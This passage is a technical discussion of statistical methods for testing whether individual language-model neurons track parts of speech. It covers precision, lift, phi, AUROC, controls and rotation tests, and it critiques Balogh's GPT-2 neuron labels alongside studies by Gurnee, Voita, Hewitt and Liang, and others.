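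A check of Balogh's seven neurons should include paragraph breaks, even though they have no part of speech. In the April preprint, Balogh reports that paragraph breaks and rare word fragments make up 27% of the tokens on which none of the seven fires. Giving paragraph breaks their own category and reporting word fragments separately would keep this evidence, part of which would be lost if the check excluded new lines, as Gurnee and colleagues do when they correlate neurons across models.

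Finally, repeating the comparison on a treebank shows how much the tagger's errors matter.

### The two-by-two table and its measures

Once each token has a tag and an activation, the researcher picks a firing threshold and counts four kinds of token:

| | In the category | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron fires | A | B |
| Neuron silent | C | D |

With N for the total number of tokens, the main measures are:

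- Precision = A / (A + B), the share of firings that fall in the category.
- Recall = A / (A + C), the share of the category on which the neuron fires.
- Lift = precision / ((A + C) / N), or precision divided by the category's share of all tokens. This equals recall divided by the neuron's firing rate. A lift of 1 means no association.
- Phi = (AD − BC) / √((A + B)(C + D)(A + C)(B + D)). This is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, and runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no association.

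The invented conjunction neuron from the previous section fires on 200,000 of 512,000 tokens at a threshold of 0.1, and 11,710 of those are conjunctions, out of 14,830 in the corpus. Raising the threshold changes every measure:

| Threshold | Precision | Recall | Lift | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.9% | 79% | 2.0 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 41% | 28% | 14 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 95% | 1.3% | 33 | 0.11 |

Precision is higher in the bottom row than in the top row, so a researcher could make the label look better or worse by choosing which threshold to report. The researcher should either fix the threshold in advance or report results for several.

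Another option is a measure with no threshold. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen token from the category has a higher activation than a randomly chosen token from outside it, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(a₁ > a₀) + ½ P(a₁ = a₀)

Here a₁ is the activation at the token from the category and a₀ is the activation at the other token. A value of 0.5 means the activations don't separate the two groups, and 1 means they separate them perfectly. The invented neuron scores about 0.75 if tokens in the same activation band count as ties. AUROC is less useful on its own for rare categories, because a neuron can score well and still have low precision. If 3% of tokens are conjunctions and 10% of the other tokens have activations as high as the conjunctions do, most of the strongly activating tokens won't be conjunctions.

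### The most N2 could score on conjunctions

According to Universal Dependencies, coordinating conjunctions make up 3% of the words in both its English web treebank (8,202 conjunctions) and a second English treebank (8,642). Their share of GPT-2's tokens is probably a little lower, since splitting rare words adds tokens but not conjunctions, but 3% is close enough for this purpose.

Suppose N2 fires on every conjunction in Balogh's 512,000 tokens. No result could be more favourable to the label as far as conjunctions go:

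| | Conjunctions | Other tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2 fires | 15,360 | 437,248 | 452,608 |
| N2 silent | 0 | 59,392 | 59,392 |
| Total | 15,360 | 496,640 | 512,000 |

Recall is 100%. Precision is 15,360 / 452,608, or 3.4%, and lift is 1 / 0.884, or 1.13. Phi is only 0.064. These are ceilings that follow from N2's firing rate, and better data couldn't raise them. For a neuron with firing rate p and a category with share q, where q is no larger than p, the ceilings are:

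highest lift = 1 / p

highest precision = q / p

highest phi = √( q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q)) )

The ceiling on lift applies to every category, so N2 can't have a lift above 1.13 for nouns, verbs or anything else. A higher threshold gives the label more room. In the March preprint, Balogh counted only activations above +0.1 and found that N2 fired on 78.3% of tokens. He did not report N2's rate at higher thresholds, but the averages for the seven neurons give an idea of what to expect:

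| Firing rule | Firing rate | Highest lift | Highest precision for a 3% category | Highest phi for a 3% category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2, beyond 0.1 in either direction | 88.4% | 1.13 | 3.4% | 0.064 |
| N2, above +0.1 | 78.3% | 1.28 | 3.8% | 0.093 |
| Average of the seven, above +0.5 | 50.9% | 1.96 | 5.9% | 0.17 |
| Average of the seven, above +1.0 | 23.4% | 4.27 | 12.8% | 0.32 |

A low lift at the April threshold would show that "Does N2 fire on conjunctions?" was a poor question, not that the label was wrong. A neuron that fires on nearly everything will almost certainly fire on conjunctions.

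### Testing what silences the neuron

A neuron can meet Balogh's criterion, a tenfold difference between its highest and lowest enrichment across classes, even when no lift can exceed 1.13. The ratio between two lifts equals the ratio between the neuron's firing rates on the two classes, so if N2 fires on 100% of one class, it meets the criterion by firing on less than 10% of another. Nearly all the information in the ratio comes from the class on which the neuron rarely fires.

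Balogh's other neurons fit this pattern. If the percentages in his appendix are firing rates, N2460's rate drops from 86.0% overall to 3.3% on "According", and N2600's drops from 79.2% to 1.8% on "natural". Because N2460's overall rate is already so high, no word could raise it by more than 14 percentage points.

Class size also matters. The classes seem to be single words, at least in the evidence Balogh lists. A sample of 500,000 tokens contains about half of GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, so the average word in it occurs about 20 times. A word that occurs only six times passes Balogh's significance threshold of 0.05 / 3,072 if N2 is silent on all six occurrences, which could come from one article. Part-of-speech tags avoid this problem because most of them cover thousands of tokens.

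To find which tags predict that N2 will not fire, the researcher swaps the rows of the table. N2 is silent on 11.6% of tokens, so the highest possible lift for silence is 1 / 0.116, or 8.6. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 12% of tokens are punctuation and N2 is silent on half of them. Punctuation would then account for 52% of N2's silences, a lift of 4.3, and phi for silence would be 0.44, about seven times the highest phi possible for N2 firing on conjunctions. This would support the part of Balogh's description in which N2 goes silent at clause boundaries, although commas inside lists would need separate treatment.

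A count by tag could also clarify how the seven neurons respond to function words. In March, Balogh described the tokens on which none of the seven fires as function words such as "a", "the" and "to". In April, he described the tokens on which all seven fire as mostly punctuation and function words. Both descriptions could be true, since function words are common enough to fill the top of almost any list. The count would show whether the neurons fire more or less often on determiners than on tokens overall.

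The change in the firing rule may be part of the explanation. Tokens on which none of the seven neurons fired made up 2.3% of the total in March and 0.1% (206 of 204,800) in April. If the neurons' activations are slightly negative on many function words, the March rule would have counted the neurons as silent on those words and the April rule as firing.

The same problem of base rates affects a larger claim in the March preprint, that the MLP implements "a soft part-of-speech tagger". Balogh coded eight neurons as on or off, found on-off patterns that were up to 41 times as common among mildly nonlinear tokens as among near-linear ones, and inferred grammatical categories from the words in each pattern. One pattern, described as "closed-class function words", contains "a", "and", "is", "the", "'s" and "had". Another, for past-tense narrative, also contains "a", "and" and "the". The 41-fold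 figure measures how the MLP treats the tokens, not their part of speech. Precision and recall for each pattern would show how well the MLP tags parts of speech.

### What the firing rule hides

The values of GELU(z) = z × Φ(z) show why the April rule, with its threshold of 0.1 in either direction, counts some negative inputs as firing:

| Input z | Φ(z) | Activation | Under the April rule |
|---|---|---|---|
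| −3 | 0.001 | −0.004 | Silent |
| −1.5 | 0.067 | −0.100 | On the borderline |
| −0.75 | 0.227 | −0.170 | Fires |
| −0.25 | 0.401 | −0.100 | On the borderline |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | Silent |
| 0.25 | 0.599 | 0.150 | Fires |

N2's firing rate rose from 78.3% to 88.4% between the two preprints, probably because of negative activations between −0.1 and −0.17. The increase is about 52,000 tokens, more than three times the number of conjunctions in the corpus, so some of N2's "firings" on conjunctions could be tokens where the neuron's input was below zero.

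The tokens where N2 is silent are just as mixed, with z close to zero on some and far below −1.5 on others. For testing what silences N2, z itself is a better measure than the activation. It is also better for computing AUROC, because GELU doesn't preserve the order of negative inputs, so z = −3 gives a higher activation than z = −0.75. A simple alternative is a table with separate rows for positive, negative and near-zero activations.

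Graded values could also support the label. N2 might be at 0.3 on most tokens and at 2 on conjunctions. The threshold counts both values as active, and the on-off version of N2 could reach an AUROC of at most 0.56 for conjunctions, while the graded version could reach 1.

Balogh's March preprint offers some evidence that the size of an activation matters. He used eight neurons to predict whether a token would be among the most nonlinear 25%. On-off values gave 79.2% accuracy and graded values gave 78.8%, so ignoring activation size did not reduce accuracy. However, always answering "no" would give 75%. When he used the same neurons to predict the size of the MLP's output, graded values explained 36% of the variance and on-off values explained 22%.

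A histogram is the best guide for choosing a threshold, and Balogh used one for N2123. He reports two peaks in its activations, a large one near 0.3 and a smaller one above 1.5, and he set the threshold for strong activity at 1.0, in the dip between them. But the larger peak is odd. It can't consist of negative activations, which never fall below −0.17, and by the March figures only 11.3% of tokens have activations above +0.1. Plotting the signed values would show which activations form the peak.

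### Why p-values are little help

Checking all 3,072 neurons in a layer against all 17 tags takes 52,224 tests. If no neuron were related to grammar, about 2,600 of those tests would still be significant at the usual 0.05 level. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about one in a million. Balogh divided by 3,072, which corrects for the number of neurons but not the number of classes he compared for each one.

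Writing down the prediction first removes most of this problem, because a researcher who predicts one tag for each of five neurons has only five tests to correct for.

Even after correction, almost any difference is significant with half a million tokens. For a two-by-two table, the chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the counts are from what independence would predict, is N times phi squared. With 512,000 tokens, a phi of 0.007 is enough to pass the corrected threshold for 52,224 tests. N2 would reach that phi by firing on 89.6% of conjunctions instead of 88.4%, a difference too small to justify a label.

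Balogh's April preprint has another example. Neuron N611 fires on 67.2% of all tokens and on 71.8% of those where N2123 is strongly active, a lift of 1.07. The preprint gives a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁰, though a rough calculation from the reported rates puts it closer to 10⁻¹⁴⁰. Either value would make the 4.6-point difference seem much more important than it is.

Both figures also depend on the assumption that tokens are independent, which is false for neighbouring tokens in an article. When Balogh estimates the MLP's effect on predictions, he accounts for this by resampling the 500 sequences as whole units 10,000 times and reporting the range of the results. The same procedure would give a sound margin of error for a lift or a phi.

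A neuron's effect size also needs to be compared with those of other neurons. Suppose N2 had a phi of 0.05 with conjunctions, close to the maximum possible for it. There would still be little reason to give N2 the conjunction label if several hundred other neurons in layer 11 had a higher phi. Computing phi for the whole layer takes almost no extra work and shows where N2 ranks.

### Syntax neurons in GPT-2 Medium

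Gurnee and colleagues tested labels from a tagger on a large scale, using an effect size instead of p-values. They worked mainly with GPT-2 Medium and first looked for neurons that activate on the same inputs in five copies of the model trained from different random starts. Using 100 million tokens, they found that 1,253 of the model's 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed their threshold. In GPT-2 Small, the share was 4.16%.

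After inspecting many of these neurons by hand, they wrote several hundred automated tests. Some used properties of the token, such as whether it contains a digit. Others used spaCy's output, including parts of speech, grammatical relations and word forms such as plurals. For each neuron and test, they computed how much of the variance in the neuron's activations the test accounts for:

score = 1 − [ (1 − β) σ²(v | y = 0) + β σ²(v | y = 1) ] / σ²(v)

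Here v is the neuron's activation, y is 1 on tokens that pass the test and 0 on the rest, β is the share of tokens that pass, and σ² is the variance. If the tag doesn't help predict the activation, the variance within the two groups is as large as the overall variance and the score is 0. If all tokens within each group have the same activation and the two groups' activations differ, the score is 1.

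Suppose a neuron averages 2.0 on determiners and 0.2 on everything else, with a variance of 0.25 within each group. If determiners make up 10% of tokens, the total variance is 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 1.8² = 0.54, and the score is 1 − 0.25 / 0.54, or 0.54. If determiners made up only 1% of tokens, the same averages and variances would give a score of 0.11. Scores for common and rare tags are therefore not directly comparable.

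Unlike a two-by-two table, the score uses the full range of activations, so the researcher doesn't need a threshold. For an on-off neuron, the score equals phi squared, so N2's ceiling for conjunctions would be 0.004. The score doesn't show the direction of the effect. A neuron whose activation is unusually low on determiners can get the same score as one whose activation is unusually high, so the researcher also has to look at the two averages.

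With these tests, Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons that respond selectively to negation, plurals or particular verb forms, and they plot 25 more examples in an appendix. These syntax neurons were not concentrated in any part of the network. These results are good evidence that single neurons can track grammatical properties across The Pile, a large and varied corpus, and not just in a list of top tokens.

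The findings of Gurnee and colleagues are weaker evidence about Balogh's neurons. Their 1,253 neurons are a selected 1.3% of the model's neurons and, unlike Balogh's seven, tend to be inactive on most tokens. The models are also retrained copies, so neuron 2 in one of them does not correspond to Balogh's N2. The most common family they found consists of neurons that respond to one particular word or word fragment, not to a grammatical category. Such a neuron can match a tag well if the tag covers only a few common words. In the web treebank, lower-case "and", "but" and "or" make up 92% of all coordinating conjunctions, so a test against that tag needs a separate control for word identity.

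### Key neurons for grammar in Llama 3

In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025) started from the tags and looked for neurons in Meta's Llama-3-8B that help to predict a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. The model has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons in each. The study used the tag of the next word, so the neurons are candidates for labels such as "predicts a noun" rather than "responds to nouns".

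Saki Norouzi and colleagues cut sentences from the British National Corpus into fragments and sampled 500,000 of them. GPT-4o-mini wrote ten continuations for each fragment, and spaCy tagged the next word in each. They kept a fragment only if the next word had the same part of speech in the original sentence and in all ten continuations. This ensures that the next word's part of speech is predictable from the context, but it also leaves out the ambiguous contexts that make up much of ordinary text. The final set had 2,000 fragments for nouns, 2,000 for verbs, 500 for adjectives and 300 for adverbs. They used half of the fragments to select neurons and half to test the selection.

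Saki Norouzi and colleagues selected neurons using integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each neuron contributes to the output by raising its value from zero in small steps and adding up the changes in the prediction. For each fragment, they kept the top 5% of neurons in each layer, about 700. For each part of speech, they then took the 100 neurons in each layer that made this list most often. Many neurons were chosen for more than one part of speech, so this left between 150 and 246 candidates per layer, 6,623 in all. Finally, they used a chi-squared test to compare how often each candidate appeared for the four parts of speech with how common those parts of speech were in the data. At a threshold of 0.05, 5,228 candidates passed.

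The study reports no correction for multiple testing. If none of the candidates had a preference, about 331 would still have passed, so such false positives could make up only a small part of the 5,228. A more serious weakness is that the candidates were already the most frequent neurons for some part of speech in the same data, which makes a preference easier to find. Passing also shows only that a preference exists, since a neuron that appears slightly more often for verbs passes along with one that appears almost exclusively for verbs.

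The other half of the data gives a fairer test. For each fragment, Saki Norouzi and colleagues recorded which of the selected neurons were in the top 5%, and they trained a classifier on these records to predict the next word's part of speech. They used 80% of the fragments for training and 20%, or about 480, for testing. Average accuracy over the 32 layers was 84%, whereas always guessing "noun" would be right about 42% of the time. Accuracy rose from 73% in the first five layers to 92% in the last five, and 97 neurons in the last layer were enough to reach 91%.

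Accuracy can hide poor performance on small classes, so the paper also reports the macro F1 score. The F1 score for one class is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and the macro version averages it over the classes, giving adverbs the same weight as nouns. The macro F1 score averaged 0.76, but with only about 30 adverbs in the test set, a few errors on them would change this figure noticeably. The results table also gives identical scores, to two decimals, for supposedly different classifiers in 31 of the 32 layers, so the layer-by-layer numbers need checking before anyone relies on them.

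The classifier's inputs are lists of the neurons that contributed most to the word the model predicted, rather than the neurons' activations. Calculating these contributions requires knowing the predicted word, so the lists may carry information about that word even if the activations alone do not. A classifier trained on activations would be a cleaner test of whether the neurons track the part of speech of the next word.

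Saki Norouzi and colleagues also switched off all 5,228 neurons, 1.1% of the total, and counted how often the predicted word changed its part of speech. As a control, they switched off the same number of randomly chosen neurons in each layer. With the selected neurons off, the part of speech changed for 59.2% of adjectives, 46.3% of verbs, 37% of adverbs and 22.3% of nouns. With the random neurons off, it changed for less than 5% of the words in each category.

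The large difference shows that these neurons matter to the prediction, but not that they are specialised for grammar. The first selection step picked neurons that strongly influence the output, and removing such neurons would probably disturb a prediction in many ways, including its part of speech. A better control would use equally influential neurons with no preference among the four tags, such as the study's 1,395 candidates that failed the chi-squared test.

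## Other explanations for a match with a part of speech

Suppose a neuron passes the tag test, so that on held-out text its activation is clearly higher on coordinating conjunctions than on other tokens, and few neurons in its layer do better. This doesn't show that the neuron responds to the category, because conjunctions have other things in common. English has only a few of them, they are frequent, they usually appear mid-sentence, and certain kinds of words tend to follow them. A neuron that responds to any of these properties could also score well.

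Balogh's evidence for labelling N2 "clausal continuation" includes three words, "and", "but" and "also", in the middle of clauses. Several explanations fit them:

| What N2 might respond to | Why the three words fit | Where the explanation could fail |
|---|---|---|
| These particular words | They are the words in question | "nor" and "yet" in the same places |
| Frequent words | All three are common | "of" and "was", which are also common |
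| The middle of a sentence | Balogh's examples are mid-clause | "But" and "Also" at the start of a sentence |
| A verb coming next | "and went", "but failed", "also won" | "and" in "salt and pepper" |
| A clause that is still going | None of the three has to end a clause | "and" where it opens a new clause |

N2 fires on most tokens, so "responds to" has to mean an activation well above its average. More examples like the first three wouldn't help much. For instance, a high activation on "or" would leave the question open, because nearly every explanation in the table predicts it. The useful test cases are those for which the explanations predict different activations.

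### Particular words

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) give a strict test for neurons that detect particular words. They studied Meta's OPT models, whose neurons output exactly zero when inactive, so there is no threshold to choose. They looked for neurons with at least 95% of their activations on one to five tokens. For each neuron, they kept only those tokens that activate it at least 95% of the time, then checked that the tokens they kept still account for 95% of its activations.

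The largest OPT model, with 66 billion parameters, has 5,351 neurons that pass. Most of them detect variants of a single word. One in layer 10 detects "he", "him" and "himself", capitalized or not. Measured against a tagger, this neuron would have a precision of nearly 100% for pronouns, although it doesn't detect "she", "it" or "they". Its recall would be low, which is one reason to report recall separately for each word in a category.

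N2 can't pass this test, because no five tokens make up most of a corpus. A simpler check is to remove the most common words from the category and recompute the score. In the English web treebank, removing lower-case "and", "but" and "or" leaves about 650 coordinating conjunctions. If N2's activation is no higher than usual on the remaining conjunctions, the tag explains its activation no better than a list of the three removed words.

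A neuron may also be responding to the previous token. Gurnee and colleagues reran their word tests with the labels shifted by one token and found many such neurons, most often in layers 4 to 6 of GPT-2 Medium. A comma often precedes "but", so a neuron that responds to a preceding comma would be more active on conjunctions than on most words. Comparing its activation on "but" in "tired but happy" and "tired, but happy" would show whether it depends on the comma.

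### Frequent words and positions

Conjunctions, determiners and prepositions are among the most common words in English, so a neuron that responds to frequent words will match all three tags. A researcher can test for this by pairing each conjunction with non-conjunctions that occur about as often in the corpus and comparing the activations within each pair.

Balogh writes that the link between his seven neurons and predictable language holds after controlling for word frequency. As evidence, he reports that the average probability of the model's top guess before the layer-11 MLP is 0.249 where all seven neurons fire and 0.057 where none does. These averages alone don't control for word frequency, because the next token may be easier to guess after common words. They also suggest another explanation for N2's activations, that it responds to how predictable the next token is, whatever the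 current word.

For position, Voita and colleagues measure how much a token's place in the text says about whether the neuron fires. This quantity is called mutual information:

I = (1/T) × Σ [ f(p) ln( f(p)/f ) + (1 − f(p)) ln( (1 − f(p))/(1 − f) ) ]

Here T is the number of positions (2,048 in their texts), f(p) is the firing rate at position p, f is the overall firing rate, and the sum runs over all positions. The result is 0 if the neuron fires equally often at every position. A neuron that fires on 60% of tokens in the first half of each text and 40% in the second half scores 0.02, and one that fires on 80% and 20% scores 0.19. Voita and colleagues count a neuron as positional if it scores above 0.05. N2 fires so often that it could score at most 0.36, which is still high enough for the test to work.

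Gurnee and colleagues found positional neurons mainly in layers 0 to 2, so position is a less likely explanation for a match in layer 11. However, both studies measured position in the whole text. To test for position in the sentence, the researcher would count words since the last full stop and compare conjunctions with other words at the same distance.

### The category of the next word

In layer 11, the most serious alternative explanation is that a neuron helps predict the next word, because this is the last layer before the model's prediction. Gurnee and colleagues found that nearly all the late-layer neurons that reappear in retrained copies of a model have output weights that raise or lower the scores of a recognisable set of tokens. In GPT-2 Medium, neurons that raise these scores become more common after the middle of the network, and neurons that lower them suddenly become much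 more common at the very end.

The suppressing neurons are easy to mislabel. For example, those that lower the scores of years are active far more often when the next token is a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons are active when a year is plausible but not certain. Such a neuron would probably be active on "in" and "since", so comparing its activations with a tagger's labels would make it look like a preposition neuron.

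One way to test whether a neuron reflects the next word's part of speech is to compare its activations with the total probability GPT-2 gives to words of that category at each point. If N2's activation follows the probability of a verb more closely than it follows the tag of the current word, "a verb is likely next" is the better label. This probability is a better variable than the next word's actual tag because GPT-2 hasn't processed the next word yet. In "The war ended in 1945" and "The war ended in Berlin", all its activations at "in" are identical, so the neuron can only reflect which words are likely to follow. Saki Norouzi and colleagues dealt with the same problem by keeping only fragments whose ten continuations all had the same part of speech.

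### Where the tagger is a poor standard

A poor match can also mislead, because taggers make mistakes. Suppose a category covers 3% of tokens, and the tagger misses 5% of its members and wrongly includes 1% of all other tokens. A neuron that fires on every true member and nothing else would then seem to have a precision of 95% and a recall of only 75%. Errors on ambiguous words do the most harm, since these words often help distinguish one explanation from another. People should therefore check the tags in a small set of test sentences by hand.

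Tags also depend on conventions. The Penn Treebank, a widely used corpus of tagged newspaper text, has one tag for prepositions and subordinating conjunctions, so "in" and "while" share it. The universal tag set separates them, and it also tags "to" as a particle in "to drink" and a preposition in "to Paris". A neuron that responds only to prepositions will therefore have lower recall under the Penn tags than under the universal tags.

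The words to the right, which only the tagger sees, also limit how well any neuron can match the tags. Take these two sentences:

- I saw her duck under the table.
- I saw her duck on the pond.

"Duck" is most naturally read as a verb in the first sentence and a noun in the second. The sentences are identical up to and including "duck", so every activation in GPT-2 at that token is identical too. Suppose a corpus contained 100 sentences with this beginning, and "duck" was a noun in 70 of them. A noun neuron would have to fire on "duck" in all 100 sentences or in none, so it would either have a precision of 70% or miss every noun.

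The researcher can leave out ambiguous cases like "I saw her duck", or have a language model write many continuations of the sentence and tag "duck" in each one. If "duck" is a noun in 70% of the continuations, the target for that token becomes 0.7 instead of 0 or 1. An intermediate activation would then count in favour of the label.

Balogh ran a small experiment on this kind of temporary ambiguity, using 15 pairs of sentences such as "After the dog struggled the vet took off the muzzle" and the same sentence with "scratched". "The vet" could be the object of "scratched" until the reader reaches "took", but it can't be the object of "struggled". At the word that resolves the ambiguity, the exception neuron, N2123, averaged 0.102 in one version and 0.105 in the other, which is no real difference. Balogh also reports that the model's surprisal at this word was higher in the ambiguous version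 in 10 of the 15 pairs, by a median of 3.1 bits. But the values he lists for the individual pairs show higher surprisal in only 8, with a median difference of 0.3 bits.

He doesn't report results for the seven labelled neurons individually, but his sentences would make a good test of N2. After "struggled", the word "the" has to begin a new clause, while after "scratched" it probably doesn't. If N2 stops activating at clause boundaries, its activation at "the" should be lower after "struggled". A tagger gives both sentences the same tags, so part of speech couldn't explain the difference.

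### One word in two roles

Many English words can be two parts of speech, which allows a stronger test than comparing different words. In "the drink" and "to drink", the word and its frequency are the same, so a neuron that responds to that word, or to common words in general, should be equally active on both. A neuron that responds to nouns should be more active on "drink" in "the drink".

The preceding word still differs between the noun and verb uses of "drink", so a neuron that responds to a preceding "the" would pass the test. The researcher needs several contexts for each role, such as "a cold drink" and "her drink" for the noun, and "they drink" and "we never drink" for the verb. The researcher should also match the contexts for position and for what is likely to come next.

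The researcher then averages over the contexts and computes one difference per word:

difference = average activation as a noun − average activation as a verb

The sample size is the number of different words, not the number of sentences. A thousand sentences containing "drink" could show only that the neuron distinguishes two uses of "drink". Positive differences for 36 of 40 words would be good evidence that the neuron distinguishes a part of speech.

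This works for only some of Balogh's labels. The label for N2361, "syntactic elaboration", could be tested on "that" as a conjunction and as a determiner. The label for N2 is harder to test, because "and" is almost always a conjunction. The closest equivalent is to compare an "and" that joins two clauses with one that joins two nouns.

Invented words provide a stricter test because the model can't have learned anything about "blick" as a word. A neuron that is more active in "the blick was heavy" than in "they blick every morning" must be using the context. Again the contexts have to vary, or the neuron may only be responding to "the". GPT-2 also splits invented words into fragments, and rare fragments are among the tokens on which few of Balogh's neurons fire. An invented noun should therefore be compared with an invented verb, ideally the same string, rather than with a real word. Failing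 this test is only weak evidence against a neuron's label, since the model may handle odd fragments badly.

### Random tags as a control

Training a probe on many neurons at once can also mislead a researcher. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as a tag, from a model's activations. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains that a probe may learn that "walk" is usually a verb without using any information about the word's role in the sentence.

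Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising words. They give every distinct word a random tag and keep it fixed, so "drink" might count as a preposition wherever it occurs. They draw these tags in proportion to how common the real ones are. A probe can score well on the random tags only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. The measure they propose is selectivity:

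selectivity = accuracy on real tags − accuracy on random tags

They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, using the Penn Treebank and its 45 tags:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer raised accuracy on real tags by 0.1 points and accuracy on random tags by 21.6 points, so nearly all of its extra capacity was used for memorising. Measuring selectivity can also change a conclusion about the model. ELMo's first layer gave 0.6 points higher accuracy on real tags than its second, but the second had higher selectivity, 31.4 compared with 26.0. Part of the first layer's advantage may come from word identity being easier to read there.

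There are two good objections to the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that random tags remove ambiguity. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one tag in the control task, so the best possible method is to look up each word's tag in the training data and guess the most common tag for words that aren't there. The control therefore can't replace the test of one word in two roles. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that the control measures only the probe. Accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the probes read a model with random weights, so it also depends on how easily a probe can identify words from the model's activations. Selectivity is useful for choosing a probe, but it doesn't measure only grammar.

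Testing a single neuron involves no trained classifier, so there is much less room for memorising. A version of the control is still useful for small categories such as conjunctions. The researcher keeps "and" in the category, replaces the other conjunctions with random words of similar frequency, and recomputes phi, the correlation between firing and the tag. If phi hardly changes over many replacements, the neuron's score came from "and".

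### Untrained models

Random weights can also produce a match with a tag. In an untrained GPT-2, each word still has its own list of numbers, which each neuron combines arbitrarily. With 3,072 neurons in a layer, some will happen to be more active on "and" and will therefore match the conjunction tag. A fair test compares the best neuron in the trained layer with the best neuron in the same layer of each of several untrained copies.

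Balogh compared GPT-2 Small with an untrained copy. In the trained model, the rate at which N2123 is strongly active varies by 94.3 percentage points depending on how many of the seven neurons fire. In the untrained copy, it varies by less than 2 points. This is good evidence that training created the pattern, but it doesn't support the names given to the seven neurons, because the comparison never uses those names.

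### Calibrated concept profiles

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, combines several of these controls in one procedure. He applied it to OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model trained largely on code, and to the elements of the programming language Python. Each element, such as the "for" that starts a loop, gets three sets of generated prompts:

- Set A contains the element in its role. For the loop, these are pieces of code with a real "for" loop.
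- Set B contains the same word outside that role, for example in a comment, a piece of quoted text or a name.
- Set C is ordinary code, generated without regard to any element.

Wilam generated the surrounding code at random, with names, nesting and neighbouring statements at the rates he found in 253,398 public Python files. There are 720 prompts in each of A and B. For every neuron, he measures the activation a at the element's first token and computes:

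score = average over A of (a − μ)/σ − average over B of (a − μ)/σ

Here μ and σ are the neuron's average and standard deviation on set C, at the same kind of position. Suppose a neuron averages 1.4 on loops and 0.6 on the word elsewhere, and σ is 0.4. Its score is (1.4 − 0.6)/0.4 = 2, so its average activation is two standard deviations higher on loops than on the word elsewhere. The scores of all 147,456 neurons make up the element's profile.

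To estimate the noise, Wilam generated A and B a second time with the same basic code structures and new surroundings. The distance between the two resulting profiles is

d = √(2(1 − cos))

where cos is their cosine similarity. The median similarity over 188 elements was 0.986, which gives a distance of about 0.17, compared with 1.41 for unrelated profiles. Wilam uses this distance as the unit for other differences. It leaves out the variation that would come from choosing other code structures, so he resamples the structures to get margins of error.

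Wilam ran two null tests on 31 elements to check that the arithmetic doesn't create a profile from nothing. He shuffled the labels A and B in one test and compared two halves of the same set in the other. All 31 elements passed both tests easily. The real profiles were typically 11 times as large as the 95th percentile of the shuffled profiles and 13 times as large as the 95th percentile of the half-set profiles. In untrained models, the profiles were much smaller and their two versions agreed less well, with a similarity of about 0.71.

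The result most relevant to parts of speech concerns one word in two roles. In Python, "for" can start a loop or stand inside a comprehension, a compact expression that builds a list. Wilam took the 7,373 neurons (5%) with the highest scores for each role. The two groups shared about 25% of their neurons, compared with 5% expected by chance and a practical ceiling of 87%, which is the overlap between two versions of the loop group. For the two roles of "if", the overlap was 27%.

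He also compared different tokens with the same role. OpenCoder has one token for an indented "for" and another for a "for" at the start of a line, and their vectors are as unrelated as those of two random tokens. When both tokens started loops, the neurons that responded most to them overlapped by 49%. In this model, then, neither the word nor the role alone determines which neurons respond most.

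The 25% figure is the overlap between neurons that distinguish "for" in loops from other uses of the word and neurons that distinguish its use in comprehensions. It doesn't measure how many neurons respond to "for" regardless of its role. Wilam subtracts the average on set B, so a neuron that responds equally to every "for" scores about zero for both roles and is in neither group.

Wilam acknowledges other weaknesses. Sets A and B for the loop differ in which statements appear nearby by more than his limit, though correcting for this left almost the same neurons in the group. How he defines the same kind of position matters more, since coarser definitions typically kept only 73% to 87% of the selected neurons. The study also covers only one model and one programming language.

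When Wilam grouped the elements by the neurons they share, the groups followed distinctions such as keywords versus built-in functions, but not most grammatical ones, such as statements versus expressions. A linear probe could tell the two roles of "for" apart with 99.9% accuracy in the trained model. A model can therefore encode a role clearly without having a separate group of neurons for it.

Wilam's roles come from Python's grammar, so a parser can assign them without error. English has no such parser, and Wilam notes that natural language would need a tagger and a definition, for each word, of what it means to be outside its role. For "drink" as a noun, set B could contain "drink" as a verb, but the choice would be much harder to defend for "and".

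### Rotating the axes

Even if a neuron passes all the tests so far, the label may not be specific to that neuron. A neuron is one axis in the space of a layer's activations, and a random mixture of neurons might match the tag just as well. Bolukbasi and colleagues found something like this in BERT, where random directions gave readable patterns as often as single coordinates did.

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested this in 12 models from six families, including four sizes of GPT-2. They studied the coordinates of the hidden state, which they also call neurons, rather than MLP neurons. For each property, they found the coordinate that correlates with it most strongly on 60% of the examples, and measured the correlation on a held-out 20%.

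They then rotated the space at random and repeated the search. A rotation replaces each coordinate with a mixture of all of them but keeps every distance between examples the same, so it loses no information. Any drop in the best correlation must therefore come from the change of axes. If the original axes were arbitrary, there would be no drop.

There was a small one for every kind of linguistic feature:

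| Feature | Average advantage of the original axes, in correlation | Models with an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an invented word has the right ending | 0.038 | 11 of 12 |
| Whether a sentence is grammatical | 0.018 | 12 of 12 |
| Whether a sentence puts a thing in the right category | 0.046 | 10 of 12 |
| Ratings of how strongly people perceive a word's meaning through each sense | 0.054 | 11 of 12 |
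| Ratings of a word's emotional tone | 0.032 | 9 of 12 |

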